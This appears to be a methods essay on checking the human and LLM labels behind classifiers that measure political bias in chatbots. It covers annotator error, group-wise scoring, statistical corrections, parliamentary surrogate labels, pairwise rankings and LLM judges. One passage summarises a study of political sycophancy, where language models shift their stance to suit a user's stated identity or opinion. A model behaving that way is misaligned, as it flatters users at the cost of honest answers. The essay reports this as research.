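Mistakes in the gold standard can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. Suppose annotators choose between two labels and get 15% of the texts wrong. Classifier 1 makes mistakes unrelated to theirs, so its measured accuracy will be too low if it does better than chance. Classifier 2 learned from these annotators and reproduces their labels on 95% of the texts, including all the wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 95% but its true accuracy is 80%.

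| | True accuracy | Accuracy measured against the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 90% | 78% |
| Classifier 2 | 80% | 95% |

Classifier 1 matches the annotators on 78% of texts, because it agrees with them when both are right (0.90 × 0.85) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.15). Classifier 2 is wrong on 20% of texts: the 15% that the annotators got wrong and another 5% where they were right and it disagreed with them. A researcher who saw only the measured accuracy would choose Classifier 2, even though it is wrong more often than Classifier 1.

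*In Validations We Trust?* (Song and colleagues, 2020) studied this risk with large-scale Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly generate artificial data with known true labels. Researchers were substantially more likely to reach a wrong conclusion about an automated method when they had not ensured the quality of the human labels they checked it against.

Oschatz and colleagues ran 63,000 simulations to compare kinds of annotation error. In each, five artificial annotators judged whether a concept was present in 1,000 documents. The annotators made random mistakes, had separate leanings, or all leaned the same way. Oschatz and colleagues recommend a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8 before training a classifier. They also regard shared leanings as the most serious problem for machine learning, because measures of agreement cannot detect them.

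The simulations also compared ways of building the training set. Using the majority label, or giving each document to one annotator, worked better than keeping only the documents on which everyone agreed. With only those documents, the classifier never learns from difficult cases. If researchers also remove the disputed texts from the test set, the F1 score will rise, but it will no longer measure performance on the texts where annotators' politics probably matter most.

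Giving each text to one annotator is safe only if the researchers assign the texts at random. If one person labels all the answers about immigration and another labels all those about taxes, the classifier will learn a different person's threshold for each topic.

### Testing on new annotators

Testing a classifier on data from new annotators can expose habits it has picked up from the annotators of its training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant ran this test in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using three question-answering and textual-entailment datasets whose annotators had written the examples themselves. The largest, MNLI, had 402,517 examples by 380 people, and the smallest, OpenBookQA, had 5,457 by 84.

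When Geva and colleagues added each writer's ID to the examples, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A gain of 1.7 points on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, was not statistically significant. BERT could also often recognise the writer from the text alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA.

They then trained BERT without certain writers' examples and tested it on those examples. In OpenBookQA, they did this for five groups of five writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

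Geva and colleagues tested whether the writers excluded from the training set had written harder examples. For individual writers, they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so those examples were not inherently hard. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI. Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody contribute to both the training set and the test set.

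These results apply to stance labels only by analogy. An annotator who clicks "neutral" leaves no writing style for a classifier to recognise, so the drop in accuracy could be much smaller. A stance classifier can instead learn the annotator's threshold, for example how much praise counts as agreement.

The most informative design has both the original annotators and new ones label the same test texts. If the classifier's macro F1 is 0.90 against the original annotators and 0.78 against the new ones, harder texts can't explain the drop. The new annotators should differ from the original annotators and stay out of their discussions.

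An F1 of 0.78 isn't necessarily bad, because the new annotators will also disagree with each other. Researchers can score each annotator against the majority label of the rest. If the annotators' average F1 is 0.79, the classifier agrees with the panel about as well as its members agree with each other. If their average is 0.90, the classifier has learned a rule that the panel doesn't share.

### Scoring by group and recalculating the bias

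Researchers who have labels from several political groups should score the classifier against each group's labels separately. Each text needs the same number of annotators from every group, because a larger group's majority label is easier to predict.

A classifier can score equally well against Democrats' and Republicans' labels even when the two groups label answers differently. For example, it might disagree with each group on 20 answers out of 100, in opposite directions. Its accuracy would be 80% against both, although the groups would differ from each other on 40 answers. Researchers should therefore also report whether the classifier chooses "agree" or "disagree" more often than each group does, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements.

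The next step is to measure how much the choice of annotators changes the published result. Researchers train a separate classifier on each annotator group's labels for the same texts, run each classifier on all the answers, and recalculate the bias score. This table gives invented results for two chatbots, where negative scores indicate a left-wing lean.

| Labels used for training | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
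|---|---|---|
| Original team | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Left-leaning annotators | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Right-leaning annotators | −0.26 | −0.07 |

Chatbot A leans left with every set of labels, but its score ranges from −0.26 to −0.16. The direction of chatbot B's lean depends on who labelled the data. The gap between the chatbots stays between 0.17 and 0.19, so the researchers could rank the two more confidently than they could state either one's lean. They should report each chatbot's range of scores next to its confidence interval. Labels from a third group of annotators could still produce scores outside that range.

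Some of the variation may come from the training itself, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the texts. Two classifiers trained on identical labels will therefore give slightly different scores. Researchers can train each classifier several times and check whether the differences between groups are larger than the differences between repeated runs. If they use a confidence threshold, they should also calculate the scores without it, because each classifier may discard different answers.

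### Correcting the classifier's errors

A classifier with a high F1 score can still distort a total if most of its errors go in one direction. Two statistical methods from 2023, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, correct for this using a sample of hand-labelled texts.

For a simple percentage, prediction-powered inference uses the same formula as the earlier method, which used a varied panel's labels to adjust a small team's totals, except that the classifier replaces the team.

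Suppose a classifier labels 34% of 10,000 answers "disagree". On a random sample of 500 further answers, it chooses "disagree" for 33% and the annotators choose it for 28%. The corrected share is 34 + (28 − 33) = 29%. If the classifier and the annotators differ on 9% of the sample, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are:

| Method | Share labelled "disagree" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 34% | 33% to 35% |
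| Hand labels alone | 28% | 24% to 32% |
| Both combined | 29% | 26% to 32% |

A confidence interval computed from the classifier's labels alone is narrow because it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. Combining those labels with the hand labels gives a more precise estimate than the hand labels alone, because the small hand-labeled sample is needed only to estimate how often the classifier and the annotators differ.

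Design-based supervised learning corrects individual labels so that researchers can use them in further analysis, such as a regression comparing several chatbots. Let "disagree" count as 1 and any other label as 0, and let π be the probability that the researchers select a text for hand labelling. For each selected text,

Adjusted label = classifier's label + (annotator's label − classifier's label) / π

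All other texts keep the classifier's label. If π is 5%, and the classifier chose "disagree" where the annotator did not, the adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. This value makes no sense for a single answer, but it corrects the total. Of 20 answers with the same mistake, researchers would check one on average. The 19 unchecked answers count as 1 each, and the checked one brings the total to 0.

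The researchers can again sample ambiguous answers more often, but every answer must have some chance of being selected, including those below a confidence threshold.

Both methods move the classifier's estimate towards the annotators' labels. In prediction-powered inference, the classifier's two shares cancel out on average, leaving the annotators' share. If the annotators choose "disagree" five percentage points too rarely, the corrected estimate will also be five points too low on average, and labelling more texts will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The correction can make the estimate worse. If the public would read 34% of the answers as "disagree", the classifier's uncorrected estimate of 34% was right, and the correction lowered it to 29%.

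The corrections are still useful if researchers apply them once with each political group's labels. This gives a range of bias scores without training a separate classifier for every group.

### Labels from parties and parliaments

Some labels need no annotators because they come from party membership, votes or other public records. GESIS, a German social science institute, hosts a validation checklist that treats comparing results with these surrogate labels and comparing them with held-out human labels as separate steps.

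Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, trained a left–right classifier on statements labelled with the parties that supported or opposed them. Stenographers in the German parliament, the Bundestag, record applause and heckling and note which party it came from. Schneider and colleagues used these reactions to label 32,246 statements. They added 1,751 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice website, for which the parties had declared their own positions. A language model then rewrote each text in five styles, such as the words of a child or a social media post, which brought the total to 570,416 texts.

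The classifier estimates how likely each of six parties is to agree with a text. To turn these probabilities into one score, Schneider and colleagues represented each party as an arrow on a half-circle. Die Linke, on the far left, points to −90°, the liberal FDP to 0° and the far-right AfD to +90°. They multiplied each arrow's length by its party's probability, added the arrows together and divided the angle of the sum by 90, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

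The best model reached an F1 of 0.84 on the reserved fifth of the data. That figure may be too high if rewritten versions of the same speech were in both the training and test sets. Tests on other kinds of text avoid this problem. The best model identified the political origin of tweets by members of parliament with 86% accuracy when the tweets had at least 100 words, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy when they were short.

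For 33 newspapers, the best model's average score differed from public ratings by 0.185. Schneider and colleagues then adjusted the parties' positions on the half-circle to fit those ratings, which reduced the error to 0.172. The abstract reports the lower figure, although it is not from an independent test. The ratings came from 1,148 people, so the check on newspapers still depended on human judgement.

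Schneider and colleagues write that the parliamentary speeches keep the author's bias out of the classifier. They do remove the stance annotators, but the researchers still decided that applause means agreement and that the FDP marks the centre. The method also introduces errors of its own:

- **Opposition parties look alike.** Die Linke and the AfD both criticise the government, so their reactions were more similar than those of the AfD and the Social Democrats.
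- **The classifier can mistake a quotation for the author's opinion.** It labels a tweet quoting a left-wing sentence as left-wing even if the author may be criticising the sentence.
- **The scale ends at the parties.** The classifier can't place a text further left than Die Linke or further right than the AfD.
- **Unfamiliar ideas can be misread.** One version gave the anarchist slogan "Property is theft" a score of 0.78, far to the right.

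Surrogate labels are better suited to checking a stance classifier than to replacing its training data. For example, parties write short explanations of their Wahl-O-Mat answers. Researchers could give these explanations to a classifier and test whether it recovers the declared positions as accurately for right-wing parties as for left-wing ones. A good result would be stronger evidence that the classifier works on clear party statements than that it works on a chatbot's hedged answers.

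### Comparing texts in pairs

People often find it easier to decide which of two texts is further left than to place either on a scale. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to check the left–right scores that 22 language models had given to 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*.

They first had 600 people label 1,000 arguments as political or not, with three labels per argument. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.305. They then selected 100 arguments that all three annotators had called political, formed 934 pairs from them, and recruited 936 people to compare the pairs. Participants chose the more left-wing statement in one version of the task and the more right-wing statement in the other. Each pair received three answers in each version.

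To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Robinson and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each argument a position θ so that

P(argument i is further right than argument j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The rankings from the two versions of the task had an alpha of 0.889. This measures agreement between two rankings that each combine about 2,800 answers, while the figure of 0.305 measures agreement between individuals on a different question, so the difference doesn't show that comparing pairs raised agreement. All three annotators gave the same answer for only about a quarter of the pairs, compared with the 11% expected from random choices among "first", "second" and "equal". The pairs were often difficult, since about a third contained arguments that the models had placed close together.

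Alpha between the human ranking and individual models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The abstract's figure of 0.86 covers only pairs on which both the people and the models were confident. It therefore leaves out the hardest cases, as does an F1 score calculated above a threshold.

Pairwise comparison removes differences in strictness, since a strict annotator and a lenient one can put texts in the same order, but it doesn't remove an idea the annotators share of what counts as left-wing. In both versions of the task, all the participants lived in the UK and had some higher education.

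A ranking also has no neutral point, so it can show that one chatbot is further left than another, but not that either leans left. The two pairs of annotators who read hedged answers differently would probably both rank a hedge between clear agreement and clear disagreement, so the dispute that changed the chatbot's score would not show up in the comparisons.

Comparing every pair of answers is rarely possible. The 88,110 answers in the study by Faulborn and colleagues would form almost 3.9 billion pairs. As a practical check, researchers could ask left-leaning and right-leaning annotators to compare the same few hundred pairs, then test how well each group's ranking matches the classifier's.

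### Using language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no training set, but researchers still have to show that its labels are right. They usually do this by comparing its labels with those of a few people, so they still have to choose annotators.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied whether 13 language models change their political stance to suit the user. Three LLM judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). To check the judges, three unpaid volunteers from the researchers' lab in Taiwan placed 100 answers on the American left–right spectrum. The average human and LLM scores correlated at 0.63.

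With 100 answers, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.49 to 0.73. The answers came from the condition in which the judges agreed least with each other, so the correlation might be higher in the other conditions. The paper doesn't report how well the volunteers agreed with each other or anything about their politics.

A correlation also can't reveal a constant lean in the judges' scores. If the judges had scored every answer two points further left, the correlation would still be 0.63. Fu and colleagues mainly analyse how much a model's score changes when the user reveals an identity or opinion, and a constant lean doesn't affect that change. They assume that the judges' bias is about the same in every condition, which would be false if, for example, a judge misread conservative arguments more often than liberal ones.

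Using three judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher on answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves, but this is again agreement between similar annotators. Two of the three judges were also among the 13 models in the study, so they graded their own answers.

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested seven LLMs for political bias in stance labelling, using four types of prompt and three datasets. Accuracy differed significantly between politically oriented tasks, but this variation was mainly between datasets. The models and prompts performed similarly. The models were less accurate when the target of a statement was ambiguous.

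The differences between datasets could reflect political bias in the models, harder texts or different annotators. Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment is clearer evidence of bias, because they changed only the party name attached to a statement.

Another approach is to train a small classifier on labels from large models. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) did this to detect biased wording in news in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. Three language models, all now old, labelled each sentence. The researchers trained one classifier on the majority labels and a comparison classifier on expert labels from a dataset called BABE.

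| | Trained on LLM labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | About 34,000 | About 3,000 |
| Score on BABE | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| Score on BASIL, a second dataset | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| Sentences labelled biased after the addition of loaded words | 66% | 41% |
| Labels unchanged after swapping one minority group for another | 85% | 90% |

The scores are *Matthews correlation coefficients*, which are 1 for a perfect match with the gold standard and about 0 for guessing. The classifier trained on LLM labels scored nearly as well as the one trained on human labels, but it needed about eleven times as many labels. When trained on only 3,000 LLM-labelled sentences, it scored 0.638 on BABE.

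The LLM labels also depended on human judgement. Horych and colleagues chose the three models by their scores on BABE's training data, and each prompt contained examples with labels from BABE. If BABE's annotators shared a political leaning, the examples could have passed it on to the LLM labels, and sharing that leaning would have raised scores in tests on BABE.

AI companies grade their own political-bias tests in a similar way. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 prompts and used one of its own models, GPT-5, to grade the answers. Fu and colleagues based some of their measures on OpenAI's report. Anthropic followed in November with a test that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare answers to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic also repeated the grading with other models. GPT-5's grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar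 comparison agreed with each other in 85%.

That is good evidence that the grading is consistent, and using a competitor's model is a sensible check against a company favouring its own product. But neither shows whether conservatives and liberals would accept the grades. Newer models will probably misread fewer texts, but when a hedge has two defensible readings, even a better model has to choose one. Researchers should therefore test an LLM judge the same way as a fine-tuned classifier, by comparing its grades with labels from several groups and recalculating the bias score with each group's labels.

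### Checklist for judging a published classifier

- **Label:** Does a label record the literal wording, the author's meaning or the reader's impression?
- **Annotators:** Who labelled the training set and the test set, what were their politics, age and occupation, and did anyone label both?
- **Agreement:** Does the paper publish the annotators' labels from before any discussion, including how often each person chose each label?
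- **Excluded texts:** How many answers did the researchers leave out because of low confidence, disagreement or an "unrelated" label, and does the F1 score cover them?
- **New annotators:** How well does the classifier match people whose labels it did not learn from?
- **Groups:** How well does it match each political group, and in which direction do the differences go?
- **Correction:** Did the researchers correct the totals with a random hand-labelled sample, and whose labels did they use?
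- **Other checks:** If the labels came from party records, pairwise comparisons or an LLM judge, who or what decided where the centre lies?
- **Result:** How much does the final bias score change when labels from a different group replace the original ones?
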